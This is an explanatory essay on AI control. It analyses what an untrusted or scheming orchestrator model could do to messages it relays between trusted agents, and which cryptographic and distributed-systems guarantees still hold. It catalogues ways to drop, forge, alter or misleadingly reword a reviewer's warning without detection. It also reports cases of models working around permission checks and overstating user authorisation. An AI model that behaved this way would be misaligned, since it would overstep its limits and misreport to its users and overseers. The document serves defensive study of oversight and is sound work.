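# Safety guarantees when an untrusted AI model relays, summarises or schedules messages between trusted components

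## What an orchestrator does and why it may not be trusted

An orchestrator is a language model that coordinates other models. It takes a request from a person, divides the work among other components, carries messages between them and reports the result. Developers now build many coding assistants and research tools this way. Most of the information each part of the system has about the other parts therefore comes from the orchestrator.

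The security question is what users can still rely on when the orchestrator may be working against them but every other component is sound. Computer scientists, cryptographers and economists studied dishonest intermediaries long before language models existed, and some of their results apply directly. Others apply poorly because an orchestrator reads and rewrites the messages it handles, which telephone exchanges and mail servers never did.

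### Agents, workers and orchestrators

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when a program around it, called a harness, acts on the text it produces. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual loop. The harness sends the model a request and a list of tools, such as a command line or a web search. The model answers with a tool call, a piece of text that names a tool and its inputs. The harness runs the tool, adds the output to the conversation and calls the model again.

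Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, defines an agent as a system that takes in information from its environment, keeps track of its state over several turns, makes and carries out plans towards a goal, and changes its environment through tools or by communicating with other agents. An orchestrator's output is mostly messages, and under this definition a message to another agent counts as an action, just as running a command does.

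A model can only use what fits in its context window, the text it can take in at one time. Logs and search results fill that window quickly, which is the usual reason an orchestrator gives subtasks to other components, called workers. In its documentation for the coding assistant Claude Code, Anthropic recommends using a worker, which it calls a subagent, when a side task would fill the main conversation with such text. The subagent reads the logs in its own context window and returns only a summary.

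Workers start with little context. Claude Code also lets one session lead a team of others. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, a new teammate receives the project's standing instructions and tools and a written assignment from the lead, but not the lead's conversation with the user. Unless the worker can reach the user some other way, it knows its task only from what the orchestrator wrote.

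The orchestrator needs few powers. OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, a guide for programmers, lists six actions. An agent can create a worker with a first task, queue a message for an existing agent, assign more work, wait for an update, interrupt another agent, and list all the agents with their status. The main agent then combines the results and writes the final response.

### A change to some payment software

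Suppose a user runs an online shop and asks for a change to its payment software to let customers pay in instalments. An orchestrator connects a coder, a tester and a reviewer, which are all agents. The last component, the release program, is ordinary software with no language model, and it puts finished code onto the live servers. This setup is realistic. OpenAI's *Subagents*, a guide to its coding assistant Codex, describes a built-in "worker" agent and a sample "reviewer" that can read files but not change them and is instructed to look for errors, security risks and missing tests.

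The orchestrator reads the request, looks through the existing code and writes an assignment for the coder. The coder makes the change and sends it back with a note. The orchestrator chooses which behaviour needs checking and assigns that job to the tester, which returns a page of passes and failures. The orchestrator then sends the code and a summary of the results to the reviewer. The reviewer reads the code, notices that a customer who cancels after the first instalment gets the full price back, and writes: "do not release until the refund bug is fixed".

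An honest orchestrator then tells the coder about the bug, has the tester check the repair and shows the new version to the reviewer. Once the reviewer approves, it tells the release program to go ahead, and tells the user that the change is live and that the reviewer caught a refund bug before the release.

The coder needs the reviewer's sentence to repair the code, the release program has to delay the launch because of it, and the user may want to know about the delay. The reviewer cannot message any of them directly, so every copy goes through the orchestrator, which may quote the sentence, shorten it or work it into an instruction of its own. The release program acts on commands and cannot read English, so some component has to turn the sentence into "wait", and in this set-up the orchestrator does so.

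Engineers call this arrangement hub-and-spoke because all components communicate only through one central component. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) used it for a team of one project manager and eight coders. A direct channel is a link between two trusted components that does not pass through the orchestrator. The payment system as described has none, but one could run from the reviewer straight to the release program.

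### Three things called a router

People who build these systems use the word "router" for three different things, and only one of them is an orchestrator.

An API router is a service that stands between a customer's software and the companies that run the models. According to Xie and colleagues, it checks who is calling, picks an account with a model provider, attaches the password for that account, forwards the request, relays the answer and records the usage for billing. Customers like it because one address and one key give them access to many providers. The customer's encrypted connection has to end at the router, which opens a second one to the provider, so the router holds the whole exchange as readable text. An agent using the router cannot tell whether it has received the provider's exact answer or a substitute.

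A model picker decides which model should answer a given query, usually to save money. Anthropic gives cost as one reason to use subagents in Claude Code, since a developer can send easy tasks to a faster, cheaper model such as Haiku. The picker doesn't write any of the answer itself, but a bad choice of model produces a worse answer.

An orchestrating agent also "routes" in the sense OpenAI uses when it lists routing follow-up instructions among Codex's jobs. One product can contain all three kinds of routing. For example, an orchestrator in a coding assistant may hand a file search to a worker and choose a cheap model for it, while calls to both the orchestrator's and the worker's models go through the deploying company's API router.

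The distinction matters because the three have different standards of correct behaviour. For an API router the standard is exact. Let b be the request that the customer sends and b′ the request that the provider receives, and let r be the response that the provider returns and r′ the response that the customer accepts. Xie and colleagues define a faithful relay as one for which the probability

Pr[b′ ≠ b or r′ ≠ r]

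is negligible, meaning too small for any realistic attacker to exploit. The router may still fail to deliver, but it cannot get a customer to accept an altered message as genuine. No such formula fits an orchestrator as a whole. When the orchestrator condenses a page of test results into two lines, the output differs from the input because that was the job, and somebody has to judge whether the difference is a fair summary or a misleading one.

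### How developers arrange these systems in 2026

Workers are now a standard feature of coding assistants. In March, Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about these tools, linked to the documentation of seven products that have them, including Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor.

OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* says developers should first decide which agent is responsible for the answer the user reads. In a handoff, one agent passes the conversation to a specialist, and the specialist replies to the user. In the manager arrangement, the main agent keeps the conversation, calls specialists as if they were tools and writes the reply itself. The payment system uses the manager arrangement. In a handoff, the specialist's reply doesn't pass through a go-between, but the go-between may still affect what the specialist receives. OpenAI allows a handoff to carry a filtered version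 of the history, so the specialist may start with less than the user wrote.

Until recently, ordinary code did most of the coordination. A developer wrote a program that called one model, then another, and anyone who read it knew which steps would run and in what order. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API*, from September 2026, offers parallel workers, coordinated by the model, to developers who do not want to build their own orchestration. OpenAI acknowledges the tradeoff and advises developers to prefer a single agent where they need a fixed, predictable sequence of steps. This change accounts for most of the trust problem, because a model whose next decision nobody can know in advance has replaced a short program that people could inspect.

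In the system that OpenAI describes in *Multi-agent*, a worker can create workers of its own, and is then an orchestrator to them. Three workers run at once by default, but there is no fixed limit on their total number or on the depth of the tree of agents. Codex allows only one level of workers by default.

What the user gets to see also varies. In its documentation for agents that run on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI directs developers to the main agent's response for the combined result. A live stream of events shows when the main agent creates a worker, sends it input, waits for it or interrupts it, but the events can omit the text of the messages, and the stream is not a full transcript. Developers can look up each worker's history afterwards in saved records. A user of the payment system could therefore probably find out what the reviewer actually wrote, but only by checking those records, and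 a user who is satisfied with the report has little reason to check.

Anthropic's agent teams, which are experimental and off by default, look less like a hub. The lead still assigns tasks and combines the findings, but teammates message each other directly, and the user can open any teammate's transcript and message that teammate. If the payment team ran this way, the reviewer could tell the coder about the refund bug without going through the lead, and could tell the user if the user opened the reviewer's session.

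Anthropic also bars agents in a team from giving consent on the user's behalf. When one agent messages another, the harness identifies the message to the recipient as coming from another Claude session, not from the user. In the mode where a classifier (a separate automatic check) decides on permissions, the classifier treats another agent's claim that "the user approved this" as untrusted. Permission requests appear in the lead's session for the user to answer. Plans are an exception. A teammate that has to plan before it acts sends its plan to the lead's session, where the harness approves it on arrival without review by the lead. The teammate's later edits and commands still need the usual permissions.

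In these products, the harness delivers the messages and the models write them. When one teammate writes to another, the harness carries the message verbatim, and the lead has no opportunity to change it. When the same information goes through the lead, the lead reads it and writes a new message. This rewriting gives an untrusted orchestrator its power over content. If the harness is sound, a developer can remove that power over a message, without cryptography, by having the harness carry it verbatim.

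### Trusted, untrusted and scheming

In security work, a trusted component is one that people assume will follow its instructions and not work against its users, and their guarantees depend on that assumption. Xie and colleagues use the related term "trusted computing base" for all the code that must be correct for a guarantee to hold, and they keep theirs small because every added line could be wrong. A trusted component can still make mistakes, and other components can mislead it. For example, even an honest reviewer will approve outdated code if the orchestrator sends it last week's version.

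An untrusted model is one that may work against its users, so any argument that the system is safe must hold without assuming that the model is honest. A model can behave perfectly for years and still be untrusted in this sense.

Which components to treat as trusted is a choice. Xie and colleagues assume that the model and its provider are honest and that the operator of the API router is hostile. In the payment example, by contrast, the orchestrating model is untrusted, while the harness, the coder, the tester, the reviewer and the release program are all trusted.

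The assumption that the other components can be trusted is hard to justify under some systems' default settings. In the system that OpenAI describes in *Multi-agent*, the workers run on the same model as the main agent, and so does a custom subagent in Claude Code by default. If a model is suspect as an orchestrator, there seems little reason to trust a second copy of it as a reviewer. A developer who wants the assumption to hold has to give the reviewing to a person, or to a different model that there is more reason to trust. The assumption is still useful where it is too generous, because it isolates the harm that comes from the orchestrator's position alone. A guarantee that fails when every other component is honest will also fail when some of them are dishonest.

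The most serious worry is that an orchestrator might scheme, meaning that it covertly pursues aims that conflict with those of its overseers while appearing to cooperate. Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models*, on joint work from 2025, repeats the researchers' comparison with a stock trader who breaks the rules and hides it, and so can look more compliant than an honest colleague who earns less. The researchers defined a covert action as one that deliberately withholds or distorts task-relevant information. Such an action would stand out in most jobs, but an orchestrator routinely omits and rewords task-relevant information as part of honest work, so a covert omission would look much like the rest of its output.

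The evidence from 2026 is milder than that. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised, and very rare cases of it launching subagents with permission checks disabled. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions and served the user's task rather than any goal of the model's own. Anthropic's monitoring found no long-running strategic deception. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. The news site Transformer quotes OpenAI's admission that it would probably not catch the model covertly underperforming on purpose.

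None of this shows an orchestrator scheming. The cases in Anthropic's card look more like the work of an overeager employee than a saboteur. But they include a false account of what the user had permitted, and the other components in a hub-and-spoke system cannot check such statements. An overeager model might also work around a reviewer's "do not release". A user whose shop pays out wrong refunds loses the same money even if the model meant to help. An orchestrator can also file a wrong report without any motive. Anthropic warns that the lead of an agent team sometimes decides the work is finished before it is. Researchers in AI control ask more generally whether a system stays safe even if the model inside it is hostile. A guarantee that holds against a hostile model also covers an overeager or careless one.

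### Hashes and digital signatures

Two tools from cryptography come up in nearly every proposal for limiting what a go-between can do.

A hash function takes a file of any size and computes a short string of fixed length, commonly 64 characters, called a hash, which serves as a fingerprint of the file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. Hashes are useful for security because of collision resistance, which Xie and colleagues list among their building blocks and which means that finding two different inputs with the same hash is too hard to do in practice. The reviewer of the payment software can therefore record the hash of the code it read. If the release program later computes the same hash from the code it has, the two are the same code.

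A hash does not show who computed it. Anyone who alters the code can compute a new hash to match, so the comparison is useful only if the reviewer's hash reaches the release program unaltered.

A digital signature is a code attached to a message that only the sender can make and anyone can check. The check fails if the message changes. The sender makes signatures with a private key, a long number kept secret, and gives everyone a linked public key to check them. Xie and colleagues require that an attacker who can obtain valid signatures on any messages they choose still cannot produce one for a new message, except with negligible probability.

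In the payment system, the reviewer would sign the sentence "do not release until the refund bug is fixed" together with the hash of the code it refers to. The orchestrator can carry the signed note, but if it changes a word or attaches the note to another version of the code, the recipient's check fails. Because the release program cannot interpret the sentence, the reviewer would in practice sign a fixed value meaning "hold" or "approve" instead.

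This works only if the release program received the reviewer's public key from somebody other than the orchestrator, and the orchestrator has no access to the private key. Without the first condition, the signatures being checked could be anyone's. The second takes some care to meet in current products. In the system that OpenAI documents for GPT-6 Astra, the coordinator and its subagents share one set of files, so any of them could use a key saved there, and a signature would not show which one had signed.

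Unlike the labels that Claude Code puts on messages between agents, which are reliable as long as the harness that adds them is sound, a signature remains reliable even when the message passes through software that nobody trusts. It therefore suits a system with a suspect model in the middle. However, a signature shows only that the reviewer wrote these words about this code, not that the reviewer was right or had the correct test results. And if the orchestrator never delivers the note, the release program has nothing to check.

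## What a dishonest intermediary can do, and how faults are classified

A dishonest orchestrator could do ten things with the reviewer's note, including failing to deliver it. Suppose for now that the note, which says "do not release until the refund bug is fixed", is neither signed nor encrypted.

### Ten powers over one warning

The orchestrator can read the warning, so it learns where the payment software is weak before the coder does. It can drop the warning or delay it until the code is live. It can also reorder messages. If the reviewer approves the code in the morning and withdraws the approval after lunch, a release program that receives the withdrawal first will take the approval as the reviewer's latest decision. Repeating a message has much the same effect, because the morning's approval, delivered again in the evening, seems to cancel the withdrawal.

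The orchestrator can forge a message that the reviewer never wrote, such as "approved", or alter a real one, for example by changing "refund bug" to "typing error". It can equivocate, which means telling different parties different things, for example by telling the coder about a refund bug but telling the user that the review went well. It can choose who receives a message, and send the warning only to the tester, which can't act on it. It can also reword the warning as "The reviewer had a comment about refunds", which is true but wouldn't lead anyone to delay a release.

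### What each power threatens

A dishonest intermediary puts five guarantees at risk. Confidentiality means only the intended recipients learn what a message contains. Integrity means what arrives is what the named sender sent and, for a series of messages, that they arrive in order and without duplicates. Completeness means the recipient has everything it should have received. Agreement means all honest recipients end up with the same version. Liveness means messages eventually arrive and work eventually proceeds.

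Integrity, completeness and liveness should be treated separately, not as one property called reliability, because they differ in what a recipient can check. The recipient can check integrity by examining a message it already has, but completeness concerns messages it does not have. If the reviewer numbers its messages and the release program has received numbers 1, 2 and 4, then number 3 is missing. But if the orchestrator withholds number 3 and everything after it, the release program receives only the first two messages, just as it would if the reviewer had sent only two. Liveness is harder still to check, because a message that has not arrived may still be on its way. A deadline can set when the release program stops waiting, but it cannot show whether the orchestrator was dishonest or the reviewer was slow.

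A developer can change which kind of failure a lost message causes by choosing what the release program does when it receives no message. If the program releases the code unless somebody objects, a lost warning lets the refund bug reach customers. If it waits for approval, a lost warning does no harm, and a lost approval only stalls the release. Waiting for approval therefore turns a failure of completeness into a failure of liveness, which is usually better because the user will notice that the change never went live.

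Engineers have analysed most of the ten powers for messaging servers. Messaging Layer Security is a protocol for encrypted group chats. *The Messaging Layer Security (MLS) Architecture* (Beurdouche, Rescorla and colleagues) assumes an attacker who controls the whole network, including the delivery server. Even then, the server should be unable to read messages or insert any that members would accept. A counter in each sender's messages lets recipients notice when messages are lost or reordered.

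The server can still split a group so that members follow different histories, which they can detect only by comparing a value through another channel. It can also refuse to carry messages to or from one member, which the others generally cannot detect without outside information. Beurdouche and colleagues offer no technical fix for a server that won't deliver messages, and call the problem "a customer service matter".

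An orchestrator is in a stronger position than this server because it has to read messages to do its job. In MLS terms, it is a member of the group as well as the server. MLS does not prevent one member from resending another member's recent message as if it were new, because the original signature doesn't cover the counter. Beurdouche and colleagues suggest fixing this by putting a unique number inside the signed part of the message. The table assumes that the payment team's reviewer does this in every note.

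| Power | Guarantee threatened | What signed, numbered notes achieve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read | Confidentiality | Nothing; hiding the text takes encryption |
| Drop | Completeness, and liveness if work waits for the note | Expose the gap once a later note arrives |
| Delay | Liveness | Nothing, unless the recipient also has a deadline |
| Reorder | Integrity of the series | Expose it |
| Repeat | Integrity of the series | Expose it |
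| Forge | Integrity | Expose it |
| Alter | Integrity | Expose it |
| Tell different parties different things | Agreement | Prevent false versions of the reviewer's notes, but the orchestrator can still show each party a different selection |
| Choose recipients | Completeness, agreement and confidentiality | Nothing for a party that receives no notes at all |
| Rewrite | Integrity and completeness of the meaning | Nothing; the new text is the orchestrator's own |

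### Crash, omission and Byzantine faults

Engineers need to know which of these powers a faulty component will use, because defending against a component that only stops takes far fewer resources than defending against one that lies. *The power of the adversary* (Abraham, 2019) lists four types of corruption in order of severity, each of which includes all the milder ones.

In the mildest fault, a passive one, the component follows its instructions exactly, but an attacker learns everything it sees. An orchestrator with only this fault could read the warning but not interfere with it.

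A component with a crash fault works properly until it stops for good, which can happen halfway through sending the same message to several recipients. If the orchestrator crashes after telling the coder about the refund bug but before telling the release program, the two have different information, so even a crash can break agreement. Abraham distinguishes systems in which the protocol fixes the order of sending from systems in which the attacker picks which recipients receive the message before the crash. A developer who can fix the order should have the orchestrator warn the release program first.

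In an omission fault, the component keeps running, but the attacker chooses which incoming or outgoing messages to drop. An orchestrator with this fault could pass on every approval and drop every warning without writing anything false. Delaying a message past its deadline has the same effect as dropping it.

A component with a Byzantine fault may do anything. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes generals who surround a city and can communicate only by messenger. Some are traitors, who "may do anything they wish". The problem came from computer hardware, where designers often overlooked that a broken part could send conflicting information to different parts of the system.

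In the Byzantine generals problem, a commander sends an order to several lieutenants. Lamport and colleagues require that all loyal lieutenants obey the same order, and that they obey the commander's order if the commander is loyal. The first requirement is agreement. The second is close to integrity, but it concerns what the lieutenants do as well as what they receive.

The theorems in "The Byzantine Generals Problem" about how many traitors a group can tolerate do not carry over directly to a hub-and-spoke system. The basic version of the problem assumes that every message arrives as sent, that the recipient knows who sent it, and that the recipient can detect when a message is missing. These assumptions keep a traitor from interfering with messages between two loyal generals. An untrusted orchestrator carries all the messages, so it can break all three assumptions. Signatures let the recipient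 verify the sender and detect changes to the text, but they can't ensure that a message arrives.

Engineers who build such systems therefore often use a fault model slightly milder than the full Byzantine one. Powell (2004), in *Matching Distributed System Models to Reality*, calls it "authenticated arbitrary", meaning that a faulty component may do anything except pass off its own data as another component's. Powell's examples include GUARDS, a computer design for spacecraft, railways and nuclear propulsion. It uses two units if the designers assume that units fail only by crashing, three if units may behave arbitrarily but authenticate their messages, and four if they may behave arbitrarily without authentication.

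### When the attacker is the network

Cryptographers assume a similar worst case. *On the Security of Public Key Protocols* (Dolev and Yao, 1983) introduced a model in which the attacker can obtain any message on the network, stop it from arriving and put another in its place. The attacker is also a legitimate user, so honest users will start conversations with it and answer its messages. The only limit on the attacker is that it can't break the encryption.

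Their simplest example shows how much damage this allows. Suppose that the coder, A, has to send the release program, B, a database password M. Write E_B(M) for M encrypted so that only B can read it. The protocol has two steps:

1. A sends B the message (A, E_B(M), B), which gives the sender, the encrypted text and the recipient.
2. B confirms receipt by sending the password back, encrypted for A: (B, E_A(M), A).

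An orchestrator Z that carries these messages can't read E_B(M), but it can intercept A's message and send B the same encrypted text under its own name, as (Z, E_B(M), B). B replies to the apparent sender with (B, E_Z(M), Z), which Z can decrypt. Z now has the password, even though the encryption was not broken and A and B both followed the protocol.

One fix is to put the sender's name inside the encrypted text next to the password. B would then find A's name in a message marked as coming from Z, and would not reply. Dolev and Yao prove that this version is secure. They also show that adding another layer of encryption, which looks safer, makes the protocol breakable. They concluded that informal arguments that a protocol is secure are prone to error. Their definition of security is deliberately pessimistic. A protocol of this basic kind counts as insecure if any sequence of moves would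 reveal the secret, even if the attacker must wait for a conversation that may never happen.

An orchestrator fits this model well, since it carries every message and the other components expect to deal with it. However, the model assumes that honest parties can encrypt what matters, and an orchestrator has to read most of what it handles. A fixed signal from the reviewer to the release program is an exception, because the orchestrator does not need to know which signal it is carrying. If the reviewer encrypts the signal, the orchestrator becomes what Abraham calls an oblivious adversary, one that sees only the sender, the recipient and the length. It could still drop everything the reviewer sends, but it could not tell which messages were holds if "hold" and "approve" have the same length and arrive at similar times.

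Unlike a network attacker, the orchestrator also has the authority to give instructions. Honest users in the 1983 model follow a fixed protocol, whereas workers do what the orchestrator asks. It can tell the tester to check only the checkout page without forging or altering anything, so encryption would not prevent this.

### An adversary that misbehaves only when it pays

Some computer scientists have adopted economists' usual assumption that an opponent has motives. In *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005) designed a system in which people back up files on each other's machines. One intended group of users was 500 students in a dormitory. Any of them might want to store their own files but skimp on storing other people's, so the designers could not reasonably assume that only a few would cheat.

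One classification divides participants into three groups. An altruistic participant follows the protocol even when breaking it would benefit it. A rational participant has a known utility function, a formula for what it gains and loses, and breaks the protocol if and only if doing so leaves it better off. A Byzantine participant may do anything for any reason.

Penalties work against a rational adversary even if most cheating goes undetected. Say that it gains g by misbehaving, that the chance of being caught is p, and that it loses L if caught. It misbehaves only if

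g > p × L.

If audits catch one in ten cases of cheating, a penalty of ten times the gain is enough to deter an intermediary that cheats when it benefits. Abraham describes a related type, the covert adversary, which avoids cheating because it could be caught and punished.

Penalties need evidence, though, and abusing some powers leaves more of it than abusing others. In the backup system, a participant might sign a promise to store a file and later sign a reply that contains the wrong data. Aiyer and colleagues compare the two messages to a signed confession. But when a participant fails to send a message, a third party has only the accuser's word for it. Aiyer and colleagues found a similar difficulty where the protocol allows a choice. A participant may be entitled to report a timeout instead of forwarding a request, and it is hard to prove that the report was unjustified. An orchestrator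 makes choices like this routinely. If it leaves a reviewer's comment out of a report, it can plausibly claim that the comment seemed minor.

Defences designed for accidental faults may fail completely against a self-interested participant. *Rational Agreement in the Presence of Crash Faults* (2021) considers protocols that keep working when almost half of the participants crash. If messages can be late by an unknown amount, these protocols can't tolerate even one rational participant. However, a protocol that tolerates some number of Byzantine participants also tolerates that number of rational ones.

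### A model that behaves well almost always

A scheming model would probably do honest work nearly all the time, since scheming includes appearing to cooperate. The model keeps running, so its misbehaviour is not a crash fault. It is not always an omission fault either, because a covert action can distort information as well as withhold it.

A scheming orchestrator is a Byzantine fault, although the rational adversary model seems to fit it naturally. To use that model, a developer needs values for g and L, and nobody knows what a scheming model would count as a gain or whether it would mind being shut down or retrained. Aiyer and colleagues explicitly classify a participant that is pursuing an unknown utility function as Byzantine, even if its behaviour is sensible given that function.

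A Byzantine component may do anything, including following the protocol for a year and then breaking it once. The label can therefore apply to a model that has relayed messages faithfully for a year, and a proof that holds for every possible behaviour covers a later breach by that model.

Evidence about average behaviour does not. Let q be the share of messages that really matter, such as warnings before a release. Let a be the fraction of those that the orchestrator mishandles, and b the fraction of ordinary messages that it mishandles. The overall error rate is

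r = q × a + (1 − q) × b.

Since b can't be negative, we can infer from r alone only that a is at most r/q. Suppose one message in 10,000 is a critical warning, and the orchestrator mishandles one message in 10,000 overall. Then r/q is 1, and the record is consistent with an orchestrator that suppresses every warning and relays everything else perfectly. If the errors were random, any given warning would have a 99.99% chance of getting through. A developer relying on the overall rate alone would need it to be below one in a million to show that the orchestrator loses fewer than 1% of warnings. Anthropic's figure of fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions is an average of this kind, so we can infer little from it about any one rare type of message.

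Testers could instead measure *a* directly by sending many warnings. This is worth doing, but the result covers only the warnings they thought of and the conditions they set up. Aiyer and colleagues make the same objection to testing a protocol against a list of attacks its designers drew up. They ask for a proof that covers every strategy the model of the adversary allows.

Powell gives a more general reason to prefer permissive assumptions. Let X be the assumption on which a safety proof depends. Then

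Pr(system works) = Pr(system works, given X) × Pr(X) + ε,

where ε is the small chance that the system works even though X is false. Powell calls Pr(X) the coverage of the assumption. Whenever "this component only crashes" is true, "this component may do anything" is true as well, so the permissive assumption has at least as much coverage. For the orchestrator's own behaviour its coverage is 1, because no behaviour could contradict it. The assumptions that the reviewer is sound and that nobody can forge its signature can still be false.

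The permissive assumption also requires more redundancy. In Powell's comparison, tolerating two faulty units takes three units if they only crash and seven if they may do anything. The extra units can fail too, so Powell warns that a more permissive model does not necessarily give a more dependable system. With a single orchestrator, the permissive assumption instead rules out any guarantee of liveness, because every message passes through a component that may stop delivering. Developers have to do without that guarantee or add another path.

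### What only the endpoints can check

If the component in the middle may do anything, the trusted components cannot rely on its checks. Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) reached a similar conclusion in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* about networks that were merely unreliable. Their main example is a program that copies a file from one computer to another.

The argument starts from the user's goal, which is a correct file on B's disk. Correct signals on the wire are only a means to that. Many things besides the network can spoil the file: A's disk may misread it, software at either end may copy it wrongly, a processor or memory chip may glitch, or either computer may crash partway. A perfect network would still leave these four dangers.

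The program therefore needs to check the finished result. B reads the file back from its own disk, computes a checksum (a short number that depends on the whole file) and sends it to A, which compares it with the checksum of the original. If the two differ, the program starts again. The outcome then no longer depends on whether the network does its own checks. Saltzer and colleagues conclude that some functions can be completely and correctly provided only with "the knowledge and help of the application" at the endpoints.

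Checks in the middle can still save time. If a network loses one packet in a hundred, a file of 500 packets has less than a 1% chance of arriving whole, and the program would need about 150 attempts on average. But those checks may not ensure correctness. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, one network verified data on each link between gateways, and programmers assumed that this made it reliable. One gateway had a fault that swapped two neighbouring bytes about once in a million while copying data internally, where no check applied. The fault corrupted parts of an operating system's source code, and the owners had to compare their files with old printouts by hand.

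The same reasoning applies to receipts. The ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, told senders when a message had reached the destination computer. Saltzer and colleagues report that applications had little use for this, because they needed to know whether the other side had acted on the message. In the payment system, the orchestrator's message "I passed on your warning" is the same kind of receipt. The reviewer needs a statement from the release program itself that it is holding back this version of the code.

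Saltzer and colleagues designed their method to catch accidental errors. If the intermediary may be dishonest, B also has to sign the checksum it sends back to A, because the checksum travels through the same network, where an attacker could replace it with the number A expects. For the same reason, the release program should sign its confirmation and include the hash of the code in it.

They also warn that the argument is a guideline and that designers must identify the endpoints with care. In a phone call, the listener can ask the speaker to repeat a word, so the network should deliver sound quickly and tolerate some damage. Someone playing back a recorded message can't ask, so accuracy matters more than speed. For a "hold" signal, the endpoints are the reviewer and the release program, which are both trusted, and the orchestrator only relays the signal between them. But when the orchestrator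 writes a report for the user, it is itself an endpoint. An end-to-end check can prove that the report arrived unchanged, but not that the orchestrator wrote it honestly.

The user also cannot check a paraphrase the way B checks a file, because many different sentences would be fair summaries of the reviewer's warning and none has the same hash as the original. To judge whether "the reviewer had a comment about refunds" is a fair summary, the user needs the reviewer's own sentence, the time to read it and enough understanding to see that the comment was a reason not to release, and a user who has all three gains little from the summary.

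## Passing messages on unchanged

Relaying is the easiest of the orchestrator's jobs to check, because the message must arrive word for word and any change is an error. Computer scientists settled most of the theory of relaying in the early 1980s. Signatures stop a relay from falsifying messages, but it can still withhold them, and no cryptography can prevent that.

### Three generals and one traitor

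Lamport and colleagues set two conditions for solving the Byzantine generals problem. IC1 requires all loyal lieutenants to obey the same order, and IC2 requires them to obey the commander's order if the commander is loyal. If the commander is a traitor, only IC1 applies. The analysis begins by assuming that every general can reach every other general directly and that messages are "oral", meaning they carry no signature. A lieutenant can therefore change the commander's order when passing it on.

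Three generals can't meet both conditions if one of them is a traitor. Suppose the commander orders Lieutenant 1 to attack, and Lieutenant 2 then tells Lieutenant 1 "he said retreat". If the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 2 is lying, IC2 requires Lieutenant 1 to attack. But the commander could instead be a traitor who gave the two lieutenants different orders, and Lieutenant 2 could be reporting honestly. Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in both cases, so he has to attack in both.

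Likewise, Lieutenant 2 must retreat if the commander orders him to, whatever Lieutenant 1 tells him. A treacherous commander can therefore order one lieutenant to attack and the other to retreat, and both will obey, which breaks IC1. Lamport and colleagues advise readers to be suspicious of informal arguments like this one, because they have seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results, and they cite an earlier paper for the rigorous version.

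With unsigned messages, it takes at least 3m + 1 generals to tolerate m traitors. Suppose a method worked for 3m generals. Three generals could then use it by each playing the parts of m of them. A single traitor among the three would control at most m of the imaginary generals, which the method tolerates, so three generals could tolerate one traitor, which is impossible. The limit also holds for weaker requirements, such as that the loyal lieutenants attack within ten minutes of one another instead of at the same moment.

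With four generals and one traitor, a simple vote works. Each lieutenant tells the other two what the commander ordered. He then follows the majority of the three versions he has, or retreats if there is no majority. If the commander is loyal, each loyal lieutenant gets the true order from both the commander and the other loyal lieutenant, and these outvote the traitor. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants report honestly, so they have the same three versions and make the same decision.

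The number of messages grows quickly, roughly as (n − 1)(n − 2)…(n − m − 1) for n generals and m traitors. That is 120 messages for seven generals with two traitors and 3,024 for ten with three.

### What a signature changes

If the generals can sign their messages, three are enough. The commander signs his order and sends it to both lieutenants, and each lieutenant passes the signed order to the other. If a lieutenant then has only one distinct order signed by the commander, he obeys it. If he has none, or several that differ, he follows a default order that everybody knows in advance, such as "retreat".

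If Lieutenant 2 is the traitor, he can't forge a second order with the commander's signature, so Lieutenant 1 has only the true order and obeys it. If the commander is the traitor and signs both "attack" and "retreat", each lieutenant receives both orders and retreats. They also know that the commander is the traitor, because nobody else could have signed both orders. With more rounds of relaying, the same method works for any number of traitors.

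In the payment system, the orchestrator is the commander when it hands out work. It might tell the coder to refund only the instalments that a cancelling customer has paid, but tell the tester to expect a refund of the full price. If it has to sign its assignments and the two workers exchange them, they will find the contradiction and can prove to the user that it came from the orchestrator. Without signatures, they would still see that their assignments differ, but the orchestrator could claim that the coder had misquoted it.

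The workers have to exchange the assignments, though, and in a hub-and-spoke system the orchestrator carries the messages between them.

### When every path runs through a traitor

Lamport and colleagues also consider generals who can't all reach each other directly. If traitors relay every message between a loyal commander and a loyal lieutenant, nobody can guarantee that the lieutenant gets the order, so IC2 fails. If two loyal lieutenants can reach each other only through traitors, nobody can guarantee that they obey the same order, so IC1 fails. Both results hold even if every general signs every message.

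Delivery can't be guaranteed because the release program can't distinguish a "hold" that the orchestrator discarded from one that the reviewer never sent. If no hold arrives, the program can release by default, which is wrong when a hold was discarded, or wait by default, which is wrong when none was sent.

Agreement needs a longer argument, because the two workers could try to protect themselves by demanding confirmations. Lamport mentions a related puzzle, in which two generals have to agree whether to attack but their messengers may never arrive. Suppose they had a fixed exchange of messages that ended with both attacking if every message arrived, and that always left them doing the same thing. The general who sends the last message can't know whether it arrives, so he attacks either way. The other general must then attack even if the message is lost, so they can drop it from the exchange.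 They can repeat this reasoning until no messages are left, and both generals then attack without having heard from each other. Signatures don't affect this argument, because it only requires that messages can be lost.

Signed messages work with any number of traitors, as long as the loyal generals form a connected network, in which each can reach every other through loyal generals only. The problem has no solution under any weaker condition.

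Dolev (1982) proved in *The Byzantine generals strike again* that agreement without signatures is possible if and only if the faulty components make up less than one-third of the total and number less than half of the network's connectivity, which is the smallest number of components whose removal splits the network. A hub-and-spoke system has a connectivity of one, the lowest a connected network can have, because removing the orchestrator leaves no links between the remaining components. Such a system therefore can't tolerate even one faulty component. The payment system has six parties, counting the user, and only one of them could be faulty. It meets the first requirement, since unsigned voting needs only four parties to tolerate one fault, but it fails the second.

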